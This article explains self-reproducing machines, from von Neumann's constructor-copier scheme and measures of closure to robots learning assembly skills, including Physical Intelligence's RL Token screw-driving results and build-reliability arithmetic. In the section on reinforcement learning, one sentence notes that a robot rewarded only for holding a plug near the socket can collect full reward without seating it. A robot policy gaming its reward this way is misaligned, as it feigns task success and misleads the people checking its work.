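# Robots That Build and Repair Robots: From Learning Human Tools to Self-Reproducing Machines

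## What it means for a robot to make a robot, and how robots learn

A self-reproducing machine is a machine or group of machines that makes a working copy of itself from a specified supply of parts or materials. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann gave the first careful account of how one could work. Most of what followed was theory, plans for factories on the Moon, and experiments in a few laboratories with small robots that snap together. More recently, research on robots that learn to use people's tools and machines has become relevant too. A robot that can drive a screw, load a milling machine and connect a cable could in principle do those jobs in a robot factory, and so replace, job by job, the human labour needed to make a new robot.

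Ordinary speech does not settle how much of the work a robot must do to count as having made another robot. An arm that pushes one plug into one socket on a half-built arm has helped to make a robot, much as a worker on an assembly line helps to make a car, but it did not do the whole job or make the plug. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, a short survey of attempts to build lifelike systems, wrote that factories where robots construct other robots "have never existed in the real world". That is true if constructing means doing the whole job, but not if doing a share is enough, since robot arms already do some of the work in plants that make robot arms. It is therefore more useful to ask how large the robots' share is and which parts arrive at the factory ready-made.

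### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann designed a machine that could build another no simpler than itself. His *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), a set of lectures and drafts that Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death, presents an everyday reason to doubt that this is possible. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another would seem to need a full plan of the product plus the rules for building it, so each generation should be simpler than the one before. The book contrasts this argument with the equally obvious fact that living things produce others as complicated as themselves and, over long ages, more complicated ones.

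He imagined the machine floating in a container with a practically unlimited stock of elementary parts. These come in perhaps a dozen kinds, including girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld or cut a joint, and switches that pass signals on. The machine catches parts that drift into it, tests what they are (a switch, unlike a girder, transmits a signal) and joins them together. It has four components.

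The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine X and builds X from the parts in the container. The description, φ(X), is itself a physical object: a chain of girders in which a side girder at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0. The copier, B, duplicates any such chain. The controller, C, only starts A and B in the right order, ties the results together and cuts them loose. Now let X be A + B + C, so that the machine carries a description of its own three working components. In the 1949 lectures the process runs like this:

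1. At the start there is one machine with one description: (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
2. C starts B, which turns the one description into two.
3. C starts A, which builds a new A + B + C and uses up one of the descriptions on the way.
4. C ties the remaining description to the new machine and releases the pair.

The offspring is identical to the parent at step 1, but the parent ends up with no description and cannot reproduce again. Burks noted that if B makes three copies, both machines end up complete. In von Neumann's earlier lecture from 1948, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, A builds before B copies, but the order does not affect the logic.

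The machine can reproduce itself because it uses its description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without following it. Without a copier, the constructor would have to build the offspring's description by following instructions, as it does for any other part. φ would then have to contain a description of φ, which would contain a description of that, and so on without end. Because the copier can duplicate any chain joint by joint, φ need only describe A, B and C. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of self-replicating machines, compares this to a Lego kit that can read, execute and copy its instruction manual, which is also made of Lego. A "quine", a program that prints its own source code, uses the same trick. It holds a piece of text and uses it twice, once as a template and once as the thing to insert into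 the template. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) matches the quine to von Neumann's machine component by component.

Von Neumann considered whether the machine could inspect itself and copy what it finds, instead of using a description. To identify a part, the copier has to stimulate it and watch the reaction. In a working machine, that stimulus may set off other parts and change the original during the inspection, whereas a description stays the same while it is read. He also suspected that direct self-inspection would lead to logical contradictions, though he did not prove it. The scheme that uses a description is not circular, because A, B and C each work for any X, and the designer chooses X to be A + B + C only afterwards.

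Biologists later found much the same arrangement in cells. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions, DNA polymerase copies the DNA without interpreting it, and regulatory molecules control when each happens. They add that the match is incomplete because cells are messier.

The scheme also covers factories that also make other products. If the description includes a further device D, the machine builds D along with each copy of itself. A random error in the D part of the description passes to the offspring, which still reproduces but makes a slightly different D. An error in the part covering A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. Von Neumann guessed that a machine needs a minimum number of elementary parts, perhaps millions, before it can build others as complicated as itself, but he said he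 had no good estimate of that number.

Von Neumann's result is about organisation. It answers the objection that a machine could never contain enough information to make its equal. It leaves out fuel and energy, which von Neumann put off for later, and, as *From Idea to Reality* points out, it includes no means of repairing damage. Most importantly, it assumes that the parts already exist.

### Where the supply begins

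Von Neumann admitted that by assuming ready-made parts he had thrown away half of the problem, and possibly the more important half. He also warned that if the parts are too large, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". For example, a machine made of two halves, in a room stocked with such halves, could reproduce by pushing two of them together, but this would teach us nothing about self-reproduction.

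In *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, the roboticist Gregory Chirikjian (2022) defines the "degree of self-replication" as the complexity of the whole system divided by the complexity of its parts, using the most complicated part where they differ widely. Complexity can be measured by the number of pieces, the number of assembly steps or the energy used in production. He suggests that the ratio might be in the millions for a bacterium that assembles itself from amino acids and similar molecules, but in the tens or hundreds for artificial replicators to date. These are order-of-magnitude estimates that depend on how complexity is measured. A robot assembled from many parts can still have a low degree of self-replication if one of them is a microprocessor, because that single component contains much of the robot's complexity. How the parts are supplied also matters,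 since picking them from a neat array is much easier than finding them in a heap.

The robots in Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Robotic Budding*, rank near the bottom of this scale because an operator steered each parent, and the finished modules it collected already contained their motors, battery and microcontroller.

The dependence on supply also shows in the formal definition. Gitik (2018), in *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, calls a set of machines M₀ self-replicating if there is a set of resources R₀ such that

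G(M₀, R₀) = M₀

where G gives the machines that M₀ can generate from R₀. A condition rules out the empty case in which the machine to be produced is already among the resources. Two things follow from the formula. R₀ sits inside it, so a claim of self-reproduction that does not name the resources is incomplete. And M₀ is a set. No machine in it has to be able to copy itself, just as neither A nor B nor C can reproduce alone, and for robot factories that is the realistic case: a welding robot and a lathe may between them do what neither does separately.

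A robot factory can start from finished parts, from stock materials or from raw materials, as the plug from the half-built arm shows. If the factory only does assembly, the plug, socket and cable arrive finished and the robot connects them. If it also makes parts, it receives copper strip and plastic pellets, stamps the pins, moulds the housing and fixes the wires to the pins. If it makes the materials too, it starts from ore and from oil or gas, and has to refine the copper and make the plastic. Assembly requires dexterity, making parts requires presses and moulds, and making materials requires smelters and chemical plants, most of which come only in large sizes. When a company announces that its robots build robots, it usually means that they do assembly, and often only some steps of it.

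One firm, Ford, came close to covering all three levels for a different product, cars. Freitas and Merkle describe its River Rouge complex near Detroit, where construction began in 1918. The complex took in iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines, coalfields and plantations, and produced cars. But people ran it, and a plant that can make every part of a car may still be unable to make another plant.

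Engineers use "closure" to mean the degree to which a system can make its own components and everything else it needs to run. Freitas and Merkle divide it into matter, energy and information: whether the system can shape all the materials in its own body, power the work, and direct the work. A factory that makes its own presses but buys the chips that control them has partial closure, and the chips are its "vitamin parts". That term comes from biology. People can reproduce, but they must take in vitamin C, which most other vertebrates make for themselves.

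Closure and level are separate measures, because one factory can make its steel frames from ore but buy its processors finished. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016), a plan for building up industry in space, calls nearly full closure vastly easier than full closure, because making electronics and chips requires heavy, high-technology equipment that would absorb much of the system's effort. The paper also warns that as the industry grows exponentially, so does the mass of parts that must be sent from Earth. The meaning of a closure percentage also depends on the unit, since chips weigh very little but are among the hardest parts to make.

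### Two routes

One way to make robots that make robots is to design a compact machine, or a small set of machines, that can copy itself. Examples include von Neumann's automaton, the lunar factories, the RepRap printer that prints many of its own plastic parts, and the proposed Autofac, a small shed of automated machine tools. This approach is attractive because the seed, the initial set of machines from which the system grows, is small. Gitik defines a seed as a subset of the machines that can generate the whole set, and for a colony on another planet, the best seed is the cheapest to transport.

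A more complex self-reproducing machine can work from simpler inputs, as Chirikjian observes, but it also has more parts to reproduce. If it uses a laser to print metal, for example, it must also make lasers. Designers avoid this problem by supplying the items that are hard for the machine to make. This is a sensible engineering choice, and Chirikjian also counts it as a safety feature, because a machine that depends on outside supplies cannot multiply without limit. However, the machine still relies on a large part of industry to produce those items.

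The alternative is to start with existing industry. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman's argument that the factories of the United States, taken together, plainly can produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" An industrial economy is already close to full closure, but it needs people as well as machines. A company can therefore train general-purpose robots to do the jobs that people do in existing factories, and replace those people step by step, instead of inventing a new self-copying machine. A humanoid, a robot with roughly human arms and torso on legs or wheels, suits this plan because the workbenches, tools and door handles in those factories are designed for human bodies.

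Critics say that an economy with people in it is not self-reproducing, since it would stop without human reproduction. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system replicates itself if it produces all of its own structure, whether people or software control it. They also argue, less convincingly, that medicine might one day abolish ageing. Their definition is workable, and it keeps remotely controlled machines within the subject. But it is less useful for the factory route, because it already counts an economy controlled by people as self-reproducing and doesn't measure how the amount of human labour changes as robots take over.

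A better measure is human hours per robot, the hours of human labour still needed to produce one finished robot, counted over a stated part of the supply chain. The choice of which part to count can greatly change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot takes 1,000 hours of human work from mining to final assembly, and 100 of those hours are in final assembly. If robots take over all of final assembly, the company can truthfully report that no human assembled its product, but human hours per robot over the whole chain have fallen by only a tenth.

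The two routes also fail differently. A compact machine with 99 per cent closure stops making copies once its stock of chips runs out. A factory in which robots do 99 per cent of the work can carry on with a few employees, and each job that a robot takes over may pay for itself before the next one is ready. But the factory route needs the entire economy as its seed, including every supplier and every odd repair job. If growth outran the supply of workers, it would eventually be limited by the jobs that robots still cannot do. These are likely to be irregular jobs, which robots would need learning to handle.

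### How a robot learns to put a plug in a socket

An engineer can program an industrial arm to insert a plug by writing down a series of positions for the arm to repeat. This works as long as every plug and socket is where the engineer expected. A plug on a loose cable rarely is, because it hangs at a different angle each time. The gripper also hides the plug from the camera, and a millimetre of error leaves the pins pressing against plastic. Engineers build fixtures to hold the parts in place when a factory is making a million identical units, but factories have used people for the remaining jobs.

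A learned policy replaces the list of positions. A policy is a function that turns what a robot senses (camera images, joint angles, sometimes forces) into its next movements. The robot runs it many times a second, so each movement depends on where the plug is now. The function is a neural network, and training adjusts the large number of values in it.

The most direct training material is a demonstration, a recorded example of a person doing the task or steering a robot through it. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot with hand controllers or with a second pair of arms that the robot's arms follow. While the operator picks up a plug, turns it and pushes it into a socket, a computer records the images and commands at every instant. A teleoperated robot can also be the finished product, with no learning involved. A video often does not show whether a robot is autonomous or steered by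 a person, because the movements may be the same.

Imitation learning trains the policy to match the demonstrations. The network predicts a movement from each recorded image, and training reduces the difference between that movement and the operator's. If half of the operators brought the plug around the left side of a bracket and half around the right, a policy that minimises the average difference moves the plug down the middle, into the bracket. Modern policies therefore learn a range of plausible movements and pick one of them.

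A worse problem is that errors accumulate. Operators are good at the task, so the recordings mostly show it going well. When the policy makes a small mistake, the plug tilts more than it ever did in the recordings, which makes the next prediction less reliable and tilts the plug further. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the policy has a 1 per cent chance at each step of leaving the situations it learned from. If it always recovered at once, it would spend an average of one step outside them. If it never recovered, its chance of completing the task without leaving them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and it would spend an average of about 37 steps outside them. For a small error rate ε and T steps, that average grows roughly as εT²/2, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples it. This is a pessimistic case, because real policies recover from some slips. The usual remedy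 is to let the policy run, have an operator take over when it goes wrong, and add the rescue to the training data, so that the policy has examples of what to do with a tilted plug.

Another remedy is for the policy to make fewer decisions. Each time, it produces an action chunk, which is a short sequence of movements lasting perhaps a second. This gives the robot fewer chances to drift and makes its motion smoother. But the robot reacts late if the plug slips in the middle of a chunk, so many systems carry out only the first portion and then compute a new chunk.

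In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot tries actions and receives a reward when it succeeds, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. A person does not need to show it every movement. Rewards usually lose value with delay, so the robot also learns to be quick. If each step multiplies the reward by 0.99, a reward of 1 for seating a plug is worth 0.61 at step 50 and 0.37 at step 100. A policy that starts from human demonstrations can therefore become faster and more reliable than the people who gave them, which is hard to achieve by imitation alone. Assembly lines need that reliability because a robot with twenty connectors, each inserted with 95 per cent success, will be assembled correctly only about 36 times in a hundred.

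RL has its own difficulties. Random movements almost never seat a plug, so engineers generally start with an imitation policy and use RL to improve it. After each trial, a person or a machine has to pull the plug out again. Practice in simulation avoids the wear and the waiting, but rubbing contact and bending cables are hard to simulate well. The reward also has to measure whether the plug is seated. If a camera only checks that the plug is close to the socket, the robot can collect full reward by holding it there.

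Each policy described so far has learned one task, but a single vision-language-action model, or VLA, can perform many. A VLA is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its vision-language backbone has already been trained on a large amount of images and text, mostly from the internet, so it can match the words "the blue plug" to a patch of the image even if no robot in the training data ever touched a blue plug. Internet data contains very little about how many degrees to turn a wrist joint, so a second part, the action generator, takes the backbone's internal representation and the robot's joint positions and produces an action chunk. Some generators write movements as a string of symbols, as a language model writes words. Others start with random numbers and refine them in a few passes into a smooth trajectory, which also lets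 them choose left or right around the bracket without averaging the two.

The action generator has to learn from robots, which have different bodies. A policy's embodiment is the particular body it controls, including the arms, grippers, joints and cameras. A movement that seats a plug with a two-finger gripper can't be copied directly to a five-finger hand. Developers often train one VLA on data from several embodiments, hoping that general knowledge will transfer, such as the fact that a plug must line up before it goes in. They have to test each model on each body to see how much transfers.

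Fine-tuning is further training of a general model on data from one task. A developer might take a VLA trained on hundreds of household and workshop tasks and add a few hours of demonstrations with this plug and socket. The resulting policy needs far less new data than one trained from scratch, but people still have to collect that data. In zero-shot use, the model attempts a task without any training examples of that task. This would be very useful in a factory, where the next job is often one that nobody has recorded. However, "that task" can be defined so narrowly that examples of very similar tasks don't count. Handling a new plug is a modest step for a model trained on a hundred other plugs, but it would be remarkable for a model trained on none. The significance of a zero-shot result, like that of a claim of self-reproduction, therefore depends on what the system was given beforehand,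 which developers do not always publish.

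## Learning to use a screwdriver on a robot arm

In March 2026, Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains VLAs, showed a robot that had learned to drive a screw into a robot arm with an electric screwdriver. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg et al., 2026) describes the method, and *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (Physical Intelligence, 2026), a post for a wider audience, adds some of the results. Only the post mentions that the screw went into a robot arm; the paper refers to a "threaded receptacle". This is a small example of assembly, since the robot performed only one fastening step, on finished parts with a finished tool. But a robot has to be able to drive screws to build robots the way people build them now, and the company's general model failed at this screw about four times in five.

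### Why one small screw is hard

The screw is an M3, with a thread three millimetres across, and the screwdriver's tip must line up with its head to within a millimetre. The gripper holds the tool about 10 centimetres from the tip, so a wrist error of one degree moves the tip by about 1.7 millimetres. To keep the tip within half a millimetre, the robot must hold the angle to within about 0.3 degrees. The screw may also lean in its hole. The robot can barely see the contact, because most of the useful view comes from the wide-angle camera on the other arm's wrist. Liyiming Ke, who co-wrote the paper, said in an April 2026 interview (introduced in English by Qian in *Member's Commentary*) that "our current robots have terrible perception" and that they fail at many tasks that people can see clearly and do easily.

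The company's general model, π0.6, could usually pick up the screwdriver and bring it to the screw. It went wrong in the last few seconds, which Xu and colleagues call the critical phase. More demonstrations would help only up to a point, because human operators are also slow and inconsistent at this scale.

Reinforcement learning can overcome that limit, but the VLA has billions of parameters. Updating all of them after each attempt would be slow, and a model that large needs more attempts than a robot can make in an afternoon. Recap, an earlier method from Physical Intelligence, trained a whole VLA from experience but relies on large-scale data collection. A small network can learn within hours, but one that starts from scratch can't use what the VLA has already learned about screwdrivers and holes. Xu and colleagues therefore freeze the VLA and train a small network on a summary of what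 the VLA computes.

### Squeezing a large model into one token

The VLA converts the camera images into a long list of vectors, called embeddings, each representing one piece of the input. The team adds a small encoder that reads these embeddings plus one extra slot, and writes a summary, called the RL token, into that slot. A decoder then rebuilds the original embeddings one by one, using only the RL token and the embeddings earlier in the list. Training reduces the squared difference between the rebuilt and original embeddings. The decoder makes errors wherever the token lacks information, so training makes the token hold as much of the scene as will fit.

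RLinf's *RL Token*, an open-source reimplementation for putting a peg in a hole, compresses up to 1,024 embeddings into one token, a vector of 2,048 numbers. The team trains the encoder and decoder on the same demonstrations it uses to fine-tune the VLA on the task, then keeps the VLA and the token encoder fixed.

A weakness of this design is that reconstruction treats the tabletop as no less important than the screw. *eRLT* (2026), a follow-up, builds the token from several layers of the VLA and selects for information relevant to the action. It applies this method to plugging in a USB connector and fitting a ribbon cable to a motherboard, which resemble work inside a robot more than most laboratory tasks do. The plain token is still useful. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with a standard image-recognition network on an Ethernet-plug task, the robot completed half as many insertions in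 the same time.

### A small network that edits the large one's movements

Two small networks then learn from practice. The critic estimates how good a movement is, and the actor chooses the movement. Each has two layers of 256 units, or three layers of 512 for the screw task, so a computer can update them hundreds of times a second while the robot works. Both receive x, which consists of the RL token and the robot's readings of its own position and velocity.

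An operator gives a reward of 1 when the robot succeeds, and every other reward is 0. The critic, written Q(x, a), has to predict how much discounted reward will follow if the robot carries out the chunk of movements a in situation x. Training pulls its prediction towards a target that a computer can work out one chunk later. With the team's chunk length of ten movements, the target is

Q̂ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁹r₁₀ + γ¹⁰ E[Q′(x′, a′)]

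- r₁ to r₁₀ are the rewards during the chunk, which lasts 0.2 seconds.
- γ is a number just below 1, the discount for each step of delay.
- x′ is the situation at the end of the chunk, and a′ is the chunk that the actor would choose there.
- Q′ is a slow-moving copy of the critic, which gives a steadier target than the critic itself.
- E means an average, because the actor's choice is slightly random.

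Training reduces the squared difference between Q̂ and Q(x, a). The team trains two critics and uses the lower of their two values in the target, because the actor would otherwise learn to favor actions whose values are overestimated.

These targets pass the value of a success back to earlier steps. Once the critic assigns a high value to a tip resting squarely on the screw head, it can learn to assign nearly as high a value to a tip just above the head, and so on back to the start. The critical phase lasts 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 steps at 50 steps a second. Grouping the steps into chunks of ten shortens this chain to between 25 and 100 links. RLinf sets γ to 0.96, which gives the robot a strong incentive to finish quickly. A success 66 steps away is then worth about 0.07, while one 228 steps away is worth less than 0.0001.

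The actor receives x and also ã, the chunk that the frozen VLA proposes for the same moment. Training adjusts the actor's internal values, θ, to make this loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = E[ −Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖² ]

Here a is the chunk that the actor produces. Because of the minus sign, a higher estimate from the critic lowers the loss. The second term is the squared distance between the actor's chunk and the VLA's over all 140 numbers in a chunk (ten movements of 14 numbers each), and β sets its weight. E is the average over situations from past practice, the VLA's proposals and the actor's random variation.

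The weight β limits how far the actor moves from the VLA's proposal. If the critic's estimate rises with a steady slope g as the chunk moves away from that proposal, the loss is lowest where a − ã = g/(2β). Until the critic has found a clear improvement, g is near zero and the robot does roughly what the VLA proposes. As the critic learns that a slightly different angle works better, g grows and the actor moves further from the proposal. If β is zero, nothing keeps the actor near sensible behaviour, and it has to search 140 dimensions with only a half-trained critic to guide it. On the Ethernet task, removing the distance term reduced performance more than removing any other part of the method.

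Giving the actor ã as an input also keeps it from averaging two good routes around an obstacle, because the VLA has already picked one and the actor only has to improve it. Without ã, the actor would tend to average the routes because its output is a single bell-shaped distribution centered on one chunk.

But an actor that sees the VLA's proposal, and is penalized for deviating from it, may just copy it. Xu and colleagues prevent this with reference-action dropout, which replaces the actor's copy of ã with zeros in half of the training examples, so the actor has to learn to produce a reasonable chunk from x alone. When the robot actually performs the task, the actor always gets ã. A version that never received ã eventually did as well on the Ethernet task, but it learned more slowly and failed more often while learning.

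The VLA controls the robot at first, so that the critic has some competent attempts to learn from. All attempts go into a replay buffer, a store of past situations, movements and results that the computer samples repeatedly. An operator can also take over when the robot gets stuck. The buffer then stores the operator's movements both as the chunk that the robot carried out and in place of ã. The critic learns what the correction led to, and the distance term pulls the actor towards the operator's movement instead of the VLA's. This works because the learning is off-policy, meaning that it can use data from any source, not only the current actor.

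### How much better the robot became

Xu and colleagues tried the method on four jobs: driving the screw, threading a zip tie through its lock, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. The success rate for driving the screw rose from 20 to 65 per cent. The VLA was already fairly reliable at the two plugging jobs, and the method mainly made it faster.

The company's charts also report throughput, the number of successes in ten minutes. The values below are Michalewski's (2026) readings of those charts, from *A Polish-founded robot that drives screws faster than humans*, a blog post by the head of a recruitment-software firm. The trained policy's two plug figures are approximate because each matches the highest label on its chart.

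| Task | Successes in 10 minutes, base model | After RL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw | 1.7 | 14 | 8 |
| Zip tie | 2.8 | 13 | 5 |
| Ethernet | 147 | about 400 | 3 |
| Charger | 136 | about 600 | 4 |

Four hundred Ethernet insertions in ten minutes is one every 1.5 seconds, which leaves no time to pull the plug out after each one. The ten minutes evidently exclude the time between attempts, so the figure measures insertion speed, not the rate a production line would achieve.

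The screw figures seem to cover the whole task, including picking up the screwdriver, although the paper lists the rise from 20 to 65 per cent among the gains in critical phases. Fourteen successes at a 65 per cent success rate come to about 21 or 22 attempts in ten minutes, or 28 seconds each, which is longer than any critical phase in the paper. Xu and colleagues separately report that success on the whole task improved "by 40%" for the screw and 60 per cent for the zip tie, but they don't make clear whether these are percentage points. Either way, the trained robot still fails at about one screw in three.

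The Ethernet task gives the clearest comparison of speed. The base model took a median of 228 steps to insert the plug, people steering the robot took 146, and the trained policy took 66. At 50 steps a second, that is 4.6, 2.9 and 1.3 seconds. Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than every demonstration in the data. The base model tended to approach the port, back off, adjust and try again. The trained policy went straight in, and if the plug caught, it kept pushing and wiggled it. No operator had demonstrated the wiggle, so the robot learned this better technique through RL.

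The result doesn't support Michalewski's title, which describes a robot that is faster than humans, because the comparison is with people working through a robot. This slows people down severely. In a bin-picking test, *Introducing PhAIL* found that people moved 1,331 items an hour by hand but only 330 when they steered the robot. If teleoperation slows people by a similar factor of four in the Ethernet port task, a person working by hand would still be faster than the trained policy.

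Xu and colleagues also compared their method with four others on the Ethernet task. Two that stay closer to the VLA or to human corrections matched its success rate but were slower. Two that learn single movements instead of chunks failed. One of these, HIL-SERL, has worked on other precise tasks, but its designers ran it at 10 steps a second inside a bounded region, and here it had to run at 50 without the bounds. The result therefore supports using chunks on robots that run this fast, but doesn't show that HIL-SERL is a bad method.

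### What people did

Before any RL, operators recorded one to ten hours of demonstrations for each task. The robot then made 400 to 1,000 practice attempts. A person attended every attempt, chose when to hand control from the VLA to the actor, stepped in if needed, and marked the attempt as a success or a failure. Someone or something also had to undo the result, for instance by taking the screw out.

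The headline figure of 15 minutes covers only the robot data for the Ethernet task, which took two hours to collect because of resets and other overhead. The screw and zip tie tasks each took about five hours of data. Michalewski's claim that the robot drives a screw "after 15 minutes of learning" mistakenly uses the Ethernet figure.

Some of the human supervision could be automated. At the end of training, the team can fine-tune the VLA to predict when the operator would have handed over control, so that the finished robot switches on its own. Xu and colleagues suggest that learned reward models could replace the success labels. Resets are harder to automate because the robot would also need to learn how to take a screw out.

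The human hours needed per robot depend on how often people have to repeat this work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a robot takes 500 different operations and each takes 20 hours of human attention to teach. The total is 10,000 hours, which is one hour per robot over a run of 10,000 robots, or 100 hours per robot over a run of 100. This calculation assumes that a skill learned on one arm will work on another arm, with a different batch of screws, and under the lighting in a different factory. *Where autonomy works*, an assessment by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that most demonstrations show robots that developers have fine-tuned to one task in one setting, and it advises readers not to count on skills transferring unless someone has shown that they do.

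### Other robots that learn by practising

A success rate of 65 per cent is too low for a factory, and other work from 2026 has done better on different jobs. *EXPO-FT* (2026) fine-tunes the whole VLA instead of freezing it, and reaches reliable performance with an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data. It also learns small edits to the VLA's proposed actions. The critic rates several proposals and their edited versions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest rating. In a Stanford course report on the same work, also titled *EXPO-FT*, Hung reports 30 successes in 30 attempts on every task. The tasks include routing a string of lights and plugging it in, pushing a flower into a wine bottle and potting a pool ball.

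A robot with a true success rate of 91 per cent would still score 30 out of 30 in about one series in 17. A robot would need about 300 successes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that it succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time, and few robotics papers report tests that long. None of the *EXPO-FT* tasks involves a screwdriver, so the results do not show that its method would beat RL Token at the screw task.

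Written rules can replace some of the human work. In *EXPO-FT*, a program determines whether the robot has succeeded. For scooping candy, it counts pixels of the right colour to check that candy left the scoop over the right container. People still reset the scene after each attempt and intervened often early in training. Before RL began, they also gave the VLA enough demonstrations to reach a success rate of about 40 per cent. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) aims to reduce human intervention in long tasks by applying RL to one subtask at a time. *InsertAnything* (2026) uses simulation to practise precise insertion, so resets take no human work.

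Touch sensing might help, because the robot cannot see the contact. A person driving a screw can feel the bit drop into the head without seeing it. *TORL-VLA* (2026) adds touch sensing to online RL on a VLA, and *From Reach to Insert* (2026) uses it for assembly with tolerances below a millimetre. RL Token used only cameras and joint readings, so its 65 per cent on this screw is probably not the limit.

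Companies have also reported results from production lines, with less detail. The Robot Report relayed a claim by Sanctuary AI that its system inserted plugs into parts on a moving conveyor at the speed of an automotive customer's line. *KinetIQ Ascend*, a post by the robot maker Humanoid, describes running RL on production tasks around the clock. Extrapolating from its simulated runs, Humanoid expects its success rate to keep climbing towards 100 per cent, but the last few failures often have causes that the early ones did not, such as a part that is out of tolerance.

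Policies that learn from demonstrations alone perform much worse. The best model in the PhAIL test, a fine-tuned version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (released in April 2025), moved 64 items an hour, 5 per cent of what people moved by hand, and needed an operator about every four minutes. Newer models have probably improved on that, but the gap shows how much RL on a single step has to make up.

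### From one screw to a whole robot

If a robot needs 500 assembly operations, an illustrative figure, and its builder gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, the average build will contain five errors. If the operations succeed or fail independently, the chance of a build with no errors is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. For half of the builds to be free of errors, each operation would have to succeed 99.86 per cent of the time.

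Retries make an error-free build much more likely. If the builder detects every failure and tries once more, an operation ends in error only when both attempts fail, which happens once in 10,000 times. The chance of an error-free build is then 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The builder has to notice and repeat about five failed operations per robot, but it doesn't need to be more skilful.

Retries work well only if the builder notices almost every failure. Let p be the success rate of each attempt and d the share of failures that the builder detects. With one retry, an operation succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)dp. For p = 0.99, the chance of an error-free build is 95 per cent if the builder detects every failure, 58 per cent if it detects 90 per cent of them, and 8 per cent if it detects half. In the RL Token experiments, a person judged whether each practice attempt had succeeded.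 A factory robot would need another way to detect failures, such as a screwdriver that measures torque, or an electrical test for a plug that looks seated but makes no contact.

Retries can also make up for a low success rate, but they take time. At the screw's 65 per cent success rate, allowing up to nine attempts at each operation, with perfect detection of failures, would give the same chance of an error-free build as a 99 per cent success rate with one retry, or slightly better. This calculation unrealistically assumes that the ninth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A screw that goes in crooked may damage the thread, causing every later attempt to fail, and a dropped screw may roll out of reach. If half of all failures at the 99 per cent success rate are permanent in this way, the chance of an error-free build falls to about 8 per cent, even with perfect detection.

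Failures can also cluster in particular robots, which pushes the result the other way. Suppose nine builds in ten go perfectly, and in the tenth a knocked camera makes the builder fail at 10 per cent of its operations. The average success rate is still 99 per cent, but 90 per cent of the builds are free of errors without any retries. The average rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many good robots a factory gets. It also matters whether the errors are scattered, in which case the builder needs to retry, or share a cause, in which case someone needs to find the bad camera or the bad batch of screws.

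Errors also lead to more errors, since a slightly crooked bracket puts the next four holes out of line. Xu and colleagues saw a mild version of this. Their robot succeeded less often when it did the whole task than when it started just before the critical phase, because its earlier movements had left the tool or the part in a less convenient position. To limit this, they trained first on the critical phase alone and then on the full task, so that the actor could practise from the positions the VLA left it in.

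People can repair a robot that has errors instead of scrapping it, though. If each of the five errors in an average build takes ten minutes to find and fix, repairs add 50 minutes of human work per robot, which may be tolerable at the start. With one retry and perfect detection, the average drops to one error in every 20 robots, or 30 seconds of human work per robot.

### Remembering which screws are in

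A robot has to remember what it just tried so it can retry sensibly, and which steps it has done so it can finish a long job. But many policies act only on the current camera images. A half-tightened screw and a tight one can look identical, so a robot without memory may tighten one twice and skip the other. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes more generally that a single view often does not show how far a task has progressed, so errors build up over its stages.

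Storing every camera image would solve this in principle, but would make the model too slow to control an arm. *MEM* (Multi-Scale Embodied Memory; Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between two kinds of memory and adds both to π0.6, the same VLA that RL Token starts from.

One memory is a running summary in words. A high-level policy takes the task, the current view and its last summary, and generates a new summary and the next instruction, such as "pick up the bowl". A low-level policy turns the instruction into movements. The other memory is visual and short, and gives the low-level policy several past frames as well as the current one. To keep this fast, the model compares image patches within each frame and, in every fourth layer, also compares each patch with the patch at the same position in earlier frames. For n patches and K frames, this reduces the number of comparisons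 in such a layer from n²K² to Kn² + nK², or to about a sixth with six frames. The model then drops the old frames and passes on only the current one, which now includes information from them.

Torne and colleagues tested this in kitchens, on tasks lasting up to 15 minutes, such as cleaning up or fetching the ingredients for a recipe. They ran each policy ten times on each task. Without the visual memory, the robot could keep wiping the same surface indefinitely. Without the summary, it lost track of the recipe or left doors open.

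The short visual memory helps most with retries. A robot without it tends to repeat the same failed movement. The team let a policy fail, for instance by grasping for a chopstick at the wrong height, and had a person demonstrate the correction. They fine-tuned the model on these examples with the failed attempt still in its visual memory. The robot learned to change its grip after a miss, whereas a version without memory gained much less from the same corrections. This matters for the 95 per cent figure because a second attempt that differs from the first is less likely to fail for the same reason.

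The written summary, by contrast, works better without failed attempts. Human demonstrations rarely contain the same instruction three times in a row, so a list of every attempt soon looks unlike anything in the training data, and the high-level policy gets worse. The model therefore leaves the summary unchanged until the step succeeds. This is a problem for a robot builder, because an inspector would want to know that hole 14 took three attempts and that its thread may be damaged. A factory could log every attempt in ordinary software, outside the policy, and check the log when a fault turns up later.

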